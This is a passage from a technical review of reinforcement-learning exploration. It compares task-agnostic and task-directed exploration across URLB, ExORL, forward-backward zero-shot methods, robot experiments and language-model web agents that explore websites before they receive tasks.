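| Steps from scratch for the same score | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 600,000 | 4 |
| 300,000 | 10 |
| 200,000 | 20 |

Pretraining therefore starts to save steps after two tasks at the earliest. The true number of tasks is probably higher, because an agent trained from scratch should need fewer than 2 million steps to reach 77%. Each body has four tasks, so a fair comparison would train an agent from scratch for 600,000 steps on each. URLB trains its from-scratch baseline for only 100,000 steps per task, so its scores can't show whether pretraining saves steps overall.

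The imbalance is larger for ULEE. Its pretraining ran for up to 5 billion steps, and the search for goals added another 25%. Pappalardo then fine-tuned the agent on 2,048 fixed environments for up to 1 billion steps and found that it continued to outperform an agent trained from scratch. If the comparison had counted the full pretraining and goal search, the agent trained from scratch would have had 7.25 billion steps.

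Pratticò and colleagues do count pretraining steps. In an environment with five rooms and 109 states, ROVER needed about 7,800 steps before its policy visited at least 95% of the states within 20 episodes. They divide this by the 109 possible goals to get 72 steps per goal, and the figure stays between 63 and 74 as the number of rooms grows from three to seven. But pretraining is useful only for goals that someone actually sets. If ten are set, pretraining takes 780 steps per goal, and it is worthwhile only if it saves more than that.

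Pretraining may not need 2 million steps, however. With their lookup method, Zhao and colleagues reached 83% of the reference score on the quadruped after only 100,000 pretraining steps and the usual 100,000 fine-tuning steps. Pretraining once and fine-tuning on each of the four tasks therefore takes 500,000 steps, or 125,000 per task. If a learner from scratch needs more than 200,000 steps to reach 83%, this pretraining saves steps even when it is used for only one task.

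## Benchmark experiments with data collected before the reward was chosen

In URLB, the agent keeps its pretrained networks but empties its log when the task arrives. An agent can instead keep the log, add the new task's rewards to it, and train a policy without taking another step in the environment, as in the protocol of Jin and colleagues. Training from a fixed log is called offline reinforcement learning.

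### One log for several tasks

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built a benchmark called ExORL around this idea:

1. Collect: an agent explores for 1 million steps without reward and stores every state, action and next state.
2. Relabel: a program calculates the new task's reward for every stored step.
3. Learn: an offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled log with 500,000 updates.

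They collected logs with nine methods, the eight from URLB and random movement. For the delivery robot, a stored step into the copy room would get a reward of 1 if the task is to reach the copy room and 0 if it is to reach the archive. The log need not contain a whole route to either room. If one episode goes from the dock to a junction and another passes the junction on its way to the archive, an offline algorithm can combine them into a route from the dock to the archive.

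The main danger is that the agent will overestimate an action that the log doesn't contain. An agent that can still explore would correct the mistake by trying the action, but an agent learning offline can't. Yarats and colleagues compared five algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the log. CRR, CQL and TD3+BC each have some way to stop the policy from relying on unfamiliar actions. TD3, which was designed for agents that can keep exploring, has no such safeguard, yet it usually did best. They suggest this is because exploratory logs are varied enough to leave few gaps that would cause serious overestimates.

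TD3 nearly solved the walker's standing and walking tasks using a single log. Its running score was further from the maximum.

### When the task stays the same and when it changes

To test whether exploratory data were necessary, Yarats and colleagues also trained an agent to make the walker stand and kept a log of its data. Policies trained on this log made the walker stand well but failed to make it walk, run or flip. Policies trained on a reward-free log scored 106% higher on average across all four tasks.

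Using standing as the collection task favours exploration in this comparison, because the data from an agent that has learned to stand mostly show it standing. Data from an agent learning to run might have prepared the walker better for the other tasks. Still, in a second experiment with a more active task, data from a simulated cheetah learning to run forward did not prepare it to run backward. Adding an exploration bonus to the task reward during collection made the walker's standing data more useful for learning to walk, but it was not enough for the cheetah to learn to run backward.

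Results improved when Yarats and colleagues mixed the logs, keeping the total at 1 million steps and varying the share that came from reward-free exploration. With a share of 25%, TD3 did almost as well on the new tasks as with 100%. A small share also let TD3 match the best offline algorithm on the original task. A designer who has one task and expects others may therefore need to use only part of the data collection for exploration.

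More exploration did not always help. On a robot-arm reaching task, random movement produced better data than any of the exploration methods, because those methods sent the arm outside its workspace. On the walker's running task, the gains levelled off by 10 million steps, before the policy was optimal.

### Where exploratory data fell short

Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar experiments at the same time and were less encouraging. They compared exploratory logs with logs from an agent that knew the task, using 5 million steps in each case and CRR as the offline algorithm. Of their 14 tasks, four were for the walker, and the others involved catching a ball in a cup, turning an object with a finger and reaching with an arm. The table averages their scores, out of a maximum of 1,000:

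| How the log was collected | Ten other tasks | Four walker tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By an agent that knew the task | 947 | 984 |
| By the best task-agnostic method for each task | 950 | 444 |
| By IMPC with RND | 818 | 140 |
| By random movement | 617 | 184 |

IMPC, the paper's own method, uses a learned model to plan a route to states with a high novelty bonus. It was the best exploration method on average, but it did worse than random movement on the walker. The second row looks much better because it reports only the score of the method that did best on each task. A designer who does not know the task can't choose that method in advance.

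The walker results seem to contradict ExORL, where an agent trained on one log nearly solved standing and walking with a fifth of the steps. The offline algorithm may explain part of the difference, since TD3 usually beat CRR on exploratory logs in ExORL. Lambert and colleagues say they cannot yet separate the effects of CRR's limits from those of data quality.

They also tested what happens when the goal changes. Data collected for a task were best for that task, but even a slight change in the goal sometimes made them worse than exploratory data. The results varied too much between environments and exploration methods to support a general rule. With logs of fewer than 100,000 steps, knowing the task made little difference to how useful the data were.

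Most later work uses ExORL's logs for a different purpose. For example, the 2025 paper *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses logs from four of the collection methods to test agents that prepare their policies before they receive any reward.

### Practising in a learned model

A log contains only what happened. A world model is a network trained on the log to predict what would happen next, so an agent can use it to practise new behaviour without touching the environment. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced a method called Plan2Explore:

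1. Compress each camera image into a short code, and learn to predict how the codes change with the agent's actions.
2. Train five additional networks to predict the next image's code, as in the Disagreement method.
3. Inside the model, train a policy to reach situations where the five networks will disagree.
4. Run this policy in the real environment, add the results to the log, and return to step 1.

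When given a task, the agent relabels its logged experience with rewards, learns to predict the reward from the codes, and trains a policy on imagined experience. While exploring, planning lets the agent head for places it expects to be unfamiliar, instead of receiving a bonus only after reaching one by chance. A version that could plan only one step ahead did worse.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks with camera images. Once it was given the reward, and with no further interaction, it performed nearly as well as Dreamer, a similar agent that received the reward throughout, and did better on a one-legged hopping task. They then compared the two agents on four tasks for a simulated cheetah. Dreamer, which had data only from running forward, did well at that task but no better than random exploration at running backward or flipping in either direction. Plan2Explore did well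 at all four. Each result comes from only three training runs.

Plan2Explore keeps revising its exploration policy as data come in, which is impractical for a large fleet of robots. Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments*, therefore limit collection to a few rounds, with many explorers working in parallel. If ten robots all plan with the same model, they may all visit the same unfamiliar room and collect nearly the same data. Their method, CASCADE, trains each explorer to account for where the others will go. In Crafter, a survival game, it achieved 16 of 22 skills, more than any method they compared it with.

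World models can also help when the data come from several kinds of robot. *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pre-trained a world model on reward-free data from six robot bodies. Across 72 tasks, it reported scores about 35% higher than those of standard methods that learn from scratch.

### Reading off a policy

Relabelling and world models both leave the agent with a policy to train after the reward arrives. Zero-shot methods do this training in advance. Many of them rely on the successor measure,

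M(s₀, a₀, s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s after taking action a₀ in state s₀ and then following policy π.

A visit t steps later counts γᵗ. The measure depends on the building and the policy but not on the reward, and it gives the policy's expected return for any reward r:

Q(s₀, a₀) = sum over s of M(s₀, a₀, s) × r(s).

Suppose policy A leads to 3 discounted visits to the copy room and 1 to the mail room, while policy B leads to 1 copy room visit and 4 mail room visits, also discounted. If each copy room visit earns 2 and each mail room visit earns 1, A's return is 7 and B's is 6. If the manager swaps the rewards, A's return falls to 5 and B's rises to 9. The robot can switch to B without exploring or training again.

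With about 10⁶⁰ policies in the 100-state building, the robot can't store M for each. The forward-backward (FB) representation, from Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compresses the problem. It labels each policy with a list z of d numbers and trains two networks, F and B, so that

M(s₀, a₀, s) ≈ F(s₀, a₀, z)ᵀ B(s) × ρ(s),

where ρ(s) is the share of the log spent in state s. F describes where an action leads under policy z, and B describes a state as a destination. When someone supplies a reward, the agent calculates

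z = average over logged states of r(s) B(s),

and in each state takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Substituting the approximation for M into the formula for Q shows why this works: the sum over states turns into F(s, a, z)ᵀz. The agent is therefore always taking the action with the highest return under its own policy. If no change of action would improve a policy, it is optimal, so a perfectly trained FB representation gives the best policy for every reward.

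Sometimes a short list of features is enough. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives the example of states arranged in a ring. With just two features, the sine and cosine of the position, a related method can find an optimal policy for reaching any state, whether the ring has ten states or a thousand.

They also tested FB on three of ExORL's logs, usually specifying each task with 10,000 reward-labelled states. On average, FB achieved 81% of the score of TD3 trained separately for each task on the same relabelled log. FB reached 85% on the RND log, and the next-best zero-shot method averaged 74% across all three logs. These percentages do not measure the quality of the log, because a poor log lowers both scores. On one log, for example, even TD3 did badly on every quadruped task.

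How much an agent may compute after seeing the reward depends partly on how zero-shot reinforcement learning is defined. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) excludes both further training and planning with a world model. Its strictest definition also excludes any search that needs more computation as the number of stored policies grows. The paper divides the methods into direct ones, which learn the return for each reward, and compositional ones such as FB, which learn where policies lead and bring in the reward afterwards.

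### Can one representation serve every reward?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. For the building with 100 states and 4 actions, d must be at least 400, and in a continuous environment no finite d is enough.

With a shorter list, the error for some rewards can be arbitrarily large. Compressing 400 reward values into 50 numbers must give some non-zero rewards the code z = 0, the same code as having no reward. The agent then predicts a return of zero for every action, and multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. In practice, the error depends on how close the rewards people choose are to the limited family that a short list can represent.

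Training can also fail. F describes where a policy leads, but the policy is defined by F, so each update to F changes what F has to learn. In an environment with only three states, Zheng and colleagues found that FB had not settled on a correct representation after 100,000 updates. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only where the logged behaviour leads, which is a fixed target. When a reward arrives, the agent takes the actions that would be best if it returned to the logged behaviour afterwards. This improves on the logged behaviour by only one step, so the policy can be poor if a task requires several.

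The table gives average scores over four tasks for each robot in ExORL:

| Robot | FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |

One-step FB is much better than FB on the quadruped, but no method is best throughout, and all of them nearly fail on the arm.

An agent can also store a good policy and then choose the wrong one. The formula for z averages over the log, so when the representation is imperfect, places that the log covers densely have too much influence. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, illustrate this with a ring-shaped area where most of the data come from near the inner edge. FB blurred the shape of the rewards. Their method, ZOL, starts from FB's z and searches for a better one, weighting each logged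 step by

w = (share of time the candidate policy would spend there) / (share of the log spent there).

ZOL can estimate these weights from F and B, so the networks need no further training. Over 16 ExORL tasks, ZOL raised FB's average score from 593 to 627. On OGBench, which has harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the success rate rose only from 45% to 47%.

These numbers do not show whether ZOL is better than one-step FB. Ordinary FB averages 441 on the quadruped in the experiments of Asadulaev and colleagues and 246 in those of Zheng and colleagues. That difference is five times ZOL's gain on the same robot.

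*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) widens the range of objectives to include ones that are not simply sums of rewards, but according to the paper, representing every random policy would again require an infinite list.

### How late the reward really is

These experiments are a stricter test of preparation than fine-tuning in URLB, because the agent cannot collect more data once it is given the reward. Even so, it can often find a good policy, sometimes with almost no further computation.

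The rewards in these experiments come from standard tasks that researchers wrote independently of the data, without looking for its weaknesses. The experiments therefore test readiness for a fixed list of rewards, as in reward-agnostic exploration, rather than for every possible reward. The tasks also overlap, as they do in URLB. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that the walker's rewards for walking and running include the reward for standing.

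Relabelling also works only if the log contains what the reward depends on. If the robot recorded its position but not the noise it made, nobody can relabel the log for a task that rewards quiet deliveries.

### Gaps in the log

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) point out in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* that reward-free exploration can be slow, expensive or dangerous on a real machine. They would prefer to use existing logs, but these usually come from machines doing one job and cover much less than exploration data would.

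To test the effect of missing data, the researchers removed every leftward movement from an exploratory log of a maze. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals, but FB reached neither because it overestimated the value of the missing actions. A cautious version of FB, which lowers the predicted value of actions absent from the log for all tasks at once, reached both. Cautious versions also did better on logs cut to 100,000 steps and no worse on full logs.

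Caution helps an agent use the data it has, but it can't make up for missing data. Suppose the robot never entered the archive, and the new task gives a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Relabelling gives every logged step a reward of 0. FB's average is then also 0, so the agent receives the same code as if it had no task. A world model can predict what the archive is like, but only by extrapolating from other rooms.

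### Changes since the log was made

A log can also go out of date. Suppose the robot passed through a side door on 900 trips before the manager locked it, and has found it locked on 100 trips since. A model that counts all trips equally gives the door a 90% chance of opening. Relabelling doesn't help, because it changes the rewards but not the old transitions.

ExORL does not test for this, because only the reward changes between collection and use. In *Benchmarking World-model Learning* (2025), Warrier, Nguyen and Naim make a similar criticism of world-model research in general. They propose letting an agent explore without reward and then testing it in a different but related environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) trains one model on many variants of an environment to prepare it for such changes. Its method chooses which variants to explore with the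 aim of keeping the model's largest error across them small.

This could prepare the robot for buildings where the side door is sometimes locked, but it would still have to try the door to find out whether it is locked today.

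## Experiments that compare task-directed with task-agnostic exploration

The theorems about TOPLE prove that knowing the task can greatly reduce the exploration needed in particular systems, but those systems were designed to show this difference. Experiments on simulated and real machines give a better idea of the usual reduction. Most of them keep the task fixed, which is the situation where task-directed exploration should do best.

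### Looking for the best trajectory

Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, introduced a task-directed method called Trajectory Information Planning (TIP). The agent knows its reward function but not how its actions change the environment. It learns this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and the prediction's uncertainty. At every step, the agent does the following:

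1. Draw several models of the environment that are plausible given the data so far.
2. In each model, plan the trajectory that earns the most reward.
3. Look for a sequence of actions whose results would reveal as much as possible about the best trajectory in the real environment.
4. Take the first action in that sequence, add the result to the data, and return to step 1.

For step 3, the agent calculates

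information gain = H(S′ given D) − average over τ of H(S′ given D and τ).

Here H is entropy, D is the data so far, S′ is the set of states the agent would observe, and τ is one of the trajectories from step 2. The left-hand term measures how uncertain the agent is about what it would observe. The right-hand term measures how uncertain it would still be if it had already seen every move in the best trajectory.

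Suppose the delivery robot knows equally little about the floors of the courtyard and the west wing, and its best trajectory usually crosses the courtyard. Seeing that trajectory would remove much of the robot's uncertainty about the courtyard floor and none about the west wing, so the information gain is large for the courtyard and zero for the west wing.

Mehta and colleagues compared TIP with a task-agnostic method, DIP, that uses only the left-hand term and so finds both floors equally interesting. They also tested a greedy agent that always plans for reward and never for information. All three use the same kind of model and the same planner, so the comparison isolates what each one looks for. The table gives the median number of samples, over five runs, that each needed to match a planner that knew the true dynamics:

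| Problem | TIP | DIP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 131 | 161 | 201 |
| Plasma tracking | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma tracking with rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 251 | over 1,000 | 751 |

TIP needed the fewest samples on every problem, but its advantage over DIP ranged from about a fifth on the cart to a factor of six on plasma tracking. On plasma tracking and the robot arm, even the greedy agent, which doesn't look for information, did better than DIP, which looks for it everywhere. On the harder plasma problem, an older method that uses neural networks also succeeded, with 400 samples.

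TIP also did better when the agent had to plan all its actions in advance. On a route past lava, for example, TIP needed 41 samples, while DIP needed 101.

All the problems are small, with at most ten measurements in the state. *CIG* (2026), which proposes a newer task-agnostic bonus, points out that TIP depends on Gaussian processes and is limited to low-dimensional states. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that TIP takes a lot of computation.

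### What the task-directed agent does not learn

TIP's model was the most accurate at the points its planner needed for the task, but not on a test set spread uniformly over the environment. We would expect this from an agent that ignores whatever the task doesn't need. TIP's data could therefore be a poor basis for a different task.

Mehta and colleagues did not test a second task, but their figures allow a rough estimate of when DIP's broader data would be worth collecting. Suppose a later task is as hard as the first, DIP's data are already enough for it, and TIP's data are no use for it at all. Having DIP's data then saves as many samples as TIP would need for the new task:

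| Problem | Extra samples DIP uses at first | Samples saved on one later task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 21 | A 71% chance of a later task |
| Cart | 30 | 131 | A 23% chance of a later task |
| Plasma tracking | 230 | 46 | Five later tasks |
| Robot arm | over 749 | 251 | At least three later tasks |

These assumptions favour DIP, since the data TIP collected for the first task would probably be somewhat useful for the second. But the estimate counts only samples, and broad data are more useful if the robot cannot explore when the later task arrives.

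### Robots with little time to explore

*Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Liang, Saxena and Kroemer, 2020) compares the two kinds of exploration on real robot arms. The robot has a model of its task in which a few numbers are unknown, such as the mass of a box. It explores briefly, estimates these numbers from what it observes, and uses the completed model to plan the task. Liang and colleagues trained one exploration policy to maximise performance on the later task and another to minimise the error in the estimated numbers.

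In one experiment, the robot had to pour a given amount of water from one of two cups. It didn't know how much water either cup held, but it could weigh them by lifting them, with some error each time. It had six lifts to divide between them. It lifted each cup once and then chose which to lift for the other four. About 90% of the time, the task-directed policy chose the cup it would pour from, compared with about 60% for the task-agnostic policy. Over ten pours, the average error in the amount poured was 14 grams with the task-directed policy and 22 grams with the task-agnostic one.

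Part of this difference may be due to chance. The task-directed policy lifts the right cup 4.6 times on average, and the other policy lifts it 3.4 times. If the weighing errors are independent and equally large, the extra lifts should reduce the average error in that cup's estimated weight by only about a sixth, but the pouring error fell by more than a third.

By the same calculation, the task-directed policy lifts the other cup only 1.4 times on average instead of 2.6, so the error in that cup's estimated weight is about a third larger. If someone then asked the robot to pour from the other cup, it would be better off having explored with the task-agnostic policy.

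In another experiment, the robot pressed down on a box and dragged it to a target position and angle. The unknowns were the box's mass and its friction with the gripper and with the table. Over 48 trials with each policy, the task-directed one performed better and more consistently, while the task-agnostic one was no better than random exploration. The task-directed policy learned to begin its test drag further from the centre of the box, where the movement depends more on friction with the table.

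Liang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the limited exploration budget. With six lifts or one short drag, the robot can't measure everything accurately, so it has to choose what to measure. With an unlimited budget, both policies could measure everything well, and the advantage should disappear. Liang and colleagues expect a larger advantage in tasks where only a few of many unknowns matter, which are also the tasks where TOPLE saves the most.

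### Tasks with only one attempt

Exploring beforehand is especially useful when a mistake cannot be undone. In Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Poke and Strike*, a robot arm has to hit a puck into a goal beyond its reach. It can poke the puck first to find out how it slides, but it has only one shot. They trained the robot in simulation:

1. Train a striking policy that receives the puck's true physical properties, such as its friction and centre of mass.
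2. Give this policy a wrong value for one property at a time, and record how the success rate falls as the error grows.
3. Set a tolerance for each property, which is tight if small errors spoil the shot and loose if they don't.
4. Train an exploration policy that earns a reward when the estimates of all the properties are within their tolerances.

The robot can't know how wrong its estimates of a new puck's properties are, so it stops poking once its estimated uncertainty about every property is below a threshold that usually led to successful shots in simulation. This is close to the stopping rule in the safety case for task-directed exploration, because the robot stops when learning more is unlikely to change the result.

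In simulation, 90.1% of shots succeeded after an average of less than 1.2 seconds of exploration. Aoyama and colleagues also tried the same tolerance for every property. With the loosest tolerance, only 47.3% of shots succeeded. With the tightest, the robot brought all its estimates within tolerance in only 8% of attempts, because it also had to measure unimportant properties very accurately. A uniform tolerance between these two extremes might do better.

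On a real arm, eight of nine shots succeeded. But a puck whose centre of mass was off-centre moved differently from the simulated puck. Task-directed exploration cannot correct this kind of error, because the robot estimates only the properties that its simulator includes.

### When the reward changes

Studies of changing tasks usually compare an agent that follows only its task reward with one that is also curious. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, put agents in an endless grid scattered with red and green items. Green items give a reward of 1 and red items give −1 until the two rewards swap. Nobody tells the agent about the swap, and the environment never resets.

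With Reactive Exploration, the agent learns to predict its next observation and its next reward, and it receives

α × (error in the predicted observation) + β × (error in the predicted reward) + (1 − α − β) × (task reward).

After a change, the predictions fail, so the agent earns a bonus for exploring whatever has changed. Unlike a reward-free explorer, this agent sees the task reward throughout and explores mainly in response to a change rather than in preparation for one.

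Steinparz and colleagues added this bonus to PPO. When the rewards swapped suddenly, PPO did significantly better with the bonus than without it, whether the swaps came every million steps or every 100,000. When the rewards changed gradually, plain PPO was already close to optimal, so the bonus had little room to improve it. Making the agent's actions more random did not help after a sudden swap. Steinparz and colleagues explain that the agent already knew how to collect items and only had to learn which ones to collect.

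The differences are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the tests treat many points along the same few learning curves as independent results. The main experiments had only five runs per method.

Old data were harmful in these experiments. DQN learns from a large log of past experience, which after a swap is full of rewards that no longer apply. It failed under both sudden and gradual swaps. It recovered from a sudden swap when Steinparz and colleagues shortened the log and restarted random exploration at exactly the right moment, but an agent wouldn't normally know when that is.

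The old movements are still valid after a change of reward, however. An agent that receives the new reward function can relabel its log and keep using it. McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, show how an agent can benefit in a similar way when it has to discover the new rewards itself. Like the methods based on the successor measure, it stores where a policy leads, ψ, separately from what is rewarded at present, w:

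Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

If only the rewards change, the agent keeps ψ and relearns w from immediate rewards. McLeod and colleagues prove that this converges faster than relearning Q directly. For example, if the reward rises by 0.1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the return rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that stores ψ and w separately only has to learn the change of 0.1, rather than the change of 10 in Q.

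Task-agnostic data collected earlier can therefore be very useful after the reward changes. The best evidence still comes from experiments that relabel logged data with new rewards, such as the cheetah tests by Sekar and colleagues.

### When the dynamics change

Relabelling doesn't help if the environment starts to behave differently. Steinparz and colleagues tested such changes with a cart that has to balance a pole. When they changed only the strength of the pushes, plain PPO adapted with little trouble. They then reversed the direction of every push and doubled the pole's length and the cart's mass. PPO recovered from this change only with the curiosity bonus.

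They also changed what the agent saw in the grid. Rotating the image by 90 degrees caused plain PPO some difficulty, and swapping the colours of the items and the background made it fail completely. It recovered as soon as the old colours came back, so it hadn't forgotten what it had learned. The curiosity bonus helped with both changes. After a rotation, taking more random actions helped about as much, but after a colour swap the bonus was better.

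In all these tests, the useful exploration happened after the change. The tests do not show that task-agnostic data from before the change would have helped. With the reversed cart, such data would be misleading, because every recorded push now has the opposite effect. Practice at exploring under many different rules can help, as with ULEE, whose agent found goals under rules it had never seen.

Old data may still be valuable if the earlier dynamics return, as the old colours did. An agent can replay logs from earlier periods so that its world model doesn't forget them, but it has limited space and may not know when one period ended and the next began. *Using Curiosity for an Even Representation of Tasks* (Pathmanathan, Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser, 2023) uses curiosity to decide which data to keep, rather than to explore. In one version, the agent treats a marked change in prediction error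 as the start of a new task and gives each task an equal share of its log. In the other, it keeps the experiences with the largest prediction errors.

Both versions reduced forgetting when the changes were large, but not when the environment changed slightly at every step. The agent is then always somewhat surprised, so it can no longer use surprise to identify what is new. Curiosity also helped little after gradual changes of reward in the experiments of Steinparz and colleagues, but there it was because agents without it kept up with the changes.

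Newer methods for changing environments are not always tested in environments that change. *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (Vieira, 2026) proposes a curiosity method for changing environments with rare or absent rewards. The method was competitive with PPO and ICM on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker, but in their standard form these are fixed tasks with fixed dynamics.

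### In a new environment

In a different building, the robot's map is of no use, but its way of exploring might be. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, pretrained agents without a task in some environments and then gave them tasks in others. Their method, C-BET, uses the bonus

1/(N(s′) + N(c)),

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has reached the new state and N(c) is the number of times it has seen the same kind of change. For example, suppose the agent has reached each of two states ten times. It gets to one by an ordinary step, a kind of change it has seen 990 times, and to the other by opening a door, which it has seen ten times. The bonus is 1/1,000 for the step and 1/20 for the door, so the agent learns that doors are worth opening. To stop the bonus from fading away, the algorithm resets the counts at random moments.

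When a task arrives, the agent keeps its exploration policy fixed and adds that policy's action preferences to those of a new policy, which learns from the task's reward. The agent mostly explores at first, but as the new policy's preferences grow stronger, they increasingly determine its actions.

Parisi and colleagues pretrained agents in three grid worlds with doors, keys, balls and boxes, then tested them in ten, seven of which were new. C-BET did best overall. Its agent was nearly optimal from the start in most of the ten, even in some where it had to discover that boxes can contain keys.

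Pretraining with the other bonuses often hurt learning. Agents that used RND, ICM's curiosity bonus or a related method called RIDE learned most tasks better from scratch, with the bonus added to the task reward, than after pretraining. Parisi and colleagues explain that these bonuses depend on prediction errors, which vanished before the agents had learned to explore because the grid worlds are so predictable. A bonus based only on state counts worked well in familiar environments but transferred poorly to unfamiliar ones.

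The results were similar in realistic 3D scans of rooms. After pretraining in one apartment, C-BET visited more than twice as many places in new scenes as any other method. In many scenes, the other methods did worse than random movement.

Earlier task-agnostic experience can therefore help or hinder an agent in a new environment, depending on what its bonus trained it to look for. Parisi and colleagues did not test an agent pretrained on a task, so we can't tell from their results whether task-directed experience would have transferred better or worse.

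A curious agent may also be drawn to things that its task requires it to avoid. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) shows this in a grid world with slippery ice and lava. An agent rewarded only for gaining information discovered the most, but it kept stepping onto the ice to learn to predict where it would slide, and it often slid into the lava. Adding a reward for empowerment led to more discoveries per death.

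### A fair test of both kinds of exploration

None of these studies tests both kinds of exploration on the same change of task with equal budgets. Mehta and colleagues and Liang and colleagues compare the two fairly but never change the task. Sekar and colleagues and the ExORL experiments do change the task, but they compare task-agnostic exploration with agents that were learning to earn a reward, not with an agent like TIP that explores specifically to gain information about its task.

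TIP and DIP would be a good basis for the missing experiment, because they already share a model and a planner:

1. Give both agents the same first task and the same number of samples. Let a third agent use TIP for half of its samples and DIP for the other half.
2. Measure how well each agent does the first task.
3. Change one thing: the reward, the dynamics or the layout of the environment.
4. Tell the agents about the change, including any new reward function, and measure how well each does before it collects new data.
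5. Let all of them explore with TIP, and count the samples each needs to solve the new task. Include an agent that has thrown away its old data.

Since every agent explores the same way after the change, any difference between them must come from their earlier data. Comparison with the agent that has no old data would show whether those data helped or misled the others. If Liang and colleagues' explanation is right, TIP's lead on the first task should be largest when samples are scarce. DIP should be most likely to outperform TIP when the new reward depends on places that the first task did not need. After a change in dynamics, both might do worse than the agent without old data.

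The experiment should also vary how similar the two tasks are and count accidents as well as samples. The route past lava would be a good place to start because it already contains a hazard that an agent can enter while exploring.

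## Language-model agents that explore before they are given a task

Language models can operate browsers, phones and other software. At each step, a program sends the model its task and a description of the screen, the model outputs an action such as clicking a button or typing text, and the program carries it out. The model's training data may include a lot about online shops in general, but not where to find the returns form on a particular shop's site. The model can look for the form when a customer wants a refund, or explore the site beforehand.

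A language model starts with an advantage over the delivery robot because it can already predict roughly what people do with software. Even with no assigned task, it will probably open the order history before the cookie policy. Its exploration therefore reflects a rough estimate of q, the chance that a later task needs what it inspects. Reward-free algorithms do not take q into account.

### Naming the task afterwards

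Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, turn this kind of exploration into training examples:

1. Give a language model a website and an invented user to imitate, but no task.
2. After every four actions, have the model name an instruction that would explain everything it has done so far, such as "find a lasagne recipe without meat".
3. Have the model judge whether its actions fulfil that instruction. If they don't, abandon the episode. If they do, save the instruction and the actions as an example and continue, for up to 40 actions.
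4. Go back through each saved example and choose a new action for every page, now with the instruction in view, because the original actions may include detours.
5. Train a model to produce these actions when it receives the instruction.

This resembles relabelling in robot simulators, except that a model predicts the label instead of a program calculating a reward. Its advantage is that the instruction is certain to be possible on the site. A model that generates tasks from a home page may produce impossible ones, and it can't include anything that appears only deeper in the site.

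Other methods combine exploring and inventing tasks differently. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) clicks through an app by fixed rules and has a model describe what each click did. The model then proposes a larger task that could include the click and carries out that task to produce the example. In *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with a vague task, such as finding today's deals, and makes it more specific with every page it sees.

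In *Go-Browse*, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) have the agent look around each page and propose tasks before it attempts them. They also keep a map of the pages found so far, so the agent can start later episodes deep in the site instead of navigating there again from the home page.

The table shows how often small models completed benchmark tasks before and after training on such examples. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of common kinds of website. WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live use live websites, and AndroidWorld uses a simulated phone.

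| Source | Explored | Model trained | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | 5 self-hosted sites | Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| Murty and colleagues | 15 live sites | Llama-3.1-8B | WebVoyager | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| Gandhi and Neubig | 100 pages on 5 self-hosted sites | Qwen-2.5-7B | WebArena | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Android apps | Qwen2-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 0.9% | 17.4% |
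| Pahuja and colleagues | 49,000 live web addresses | Phi-3.5V | Mind2Web-Live | 2.4% | 18.1% |
| Pahuja and colleagues | 49,000 live web addresses | Qwen2-VL-7B | Mind2Web-Live | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The model that could already browse fairly well gained the least. The last row shows a rise from about 12 to about 16 of 83 tasks.

### What the training adds

Much of the improvement probably comes from imitating a stronger model, because a larger model usually did the exploring. In the experiments of Murty and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explored, and a model with 8 billion was trained on the results. When the smaller model explored WebArena itself, training on the results raised its success rate from 1.0% to only 5.3%. But it produced just 302 examples, so this doesn't show exactly how much the larger model contributes.

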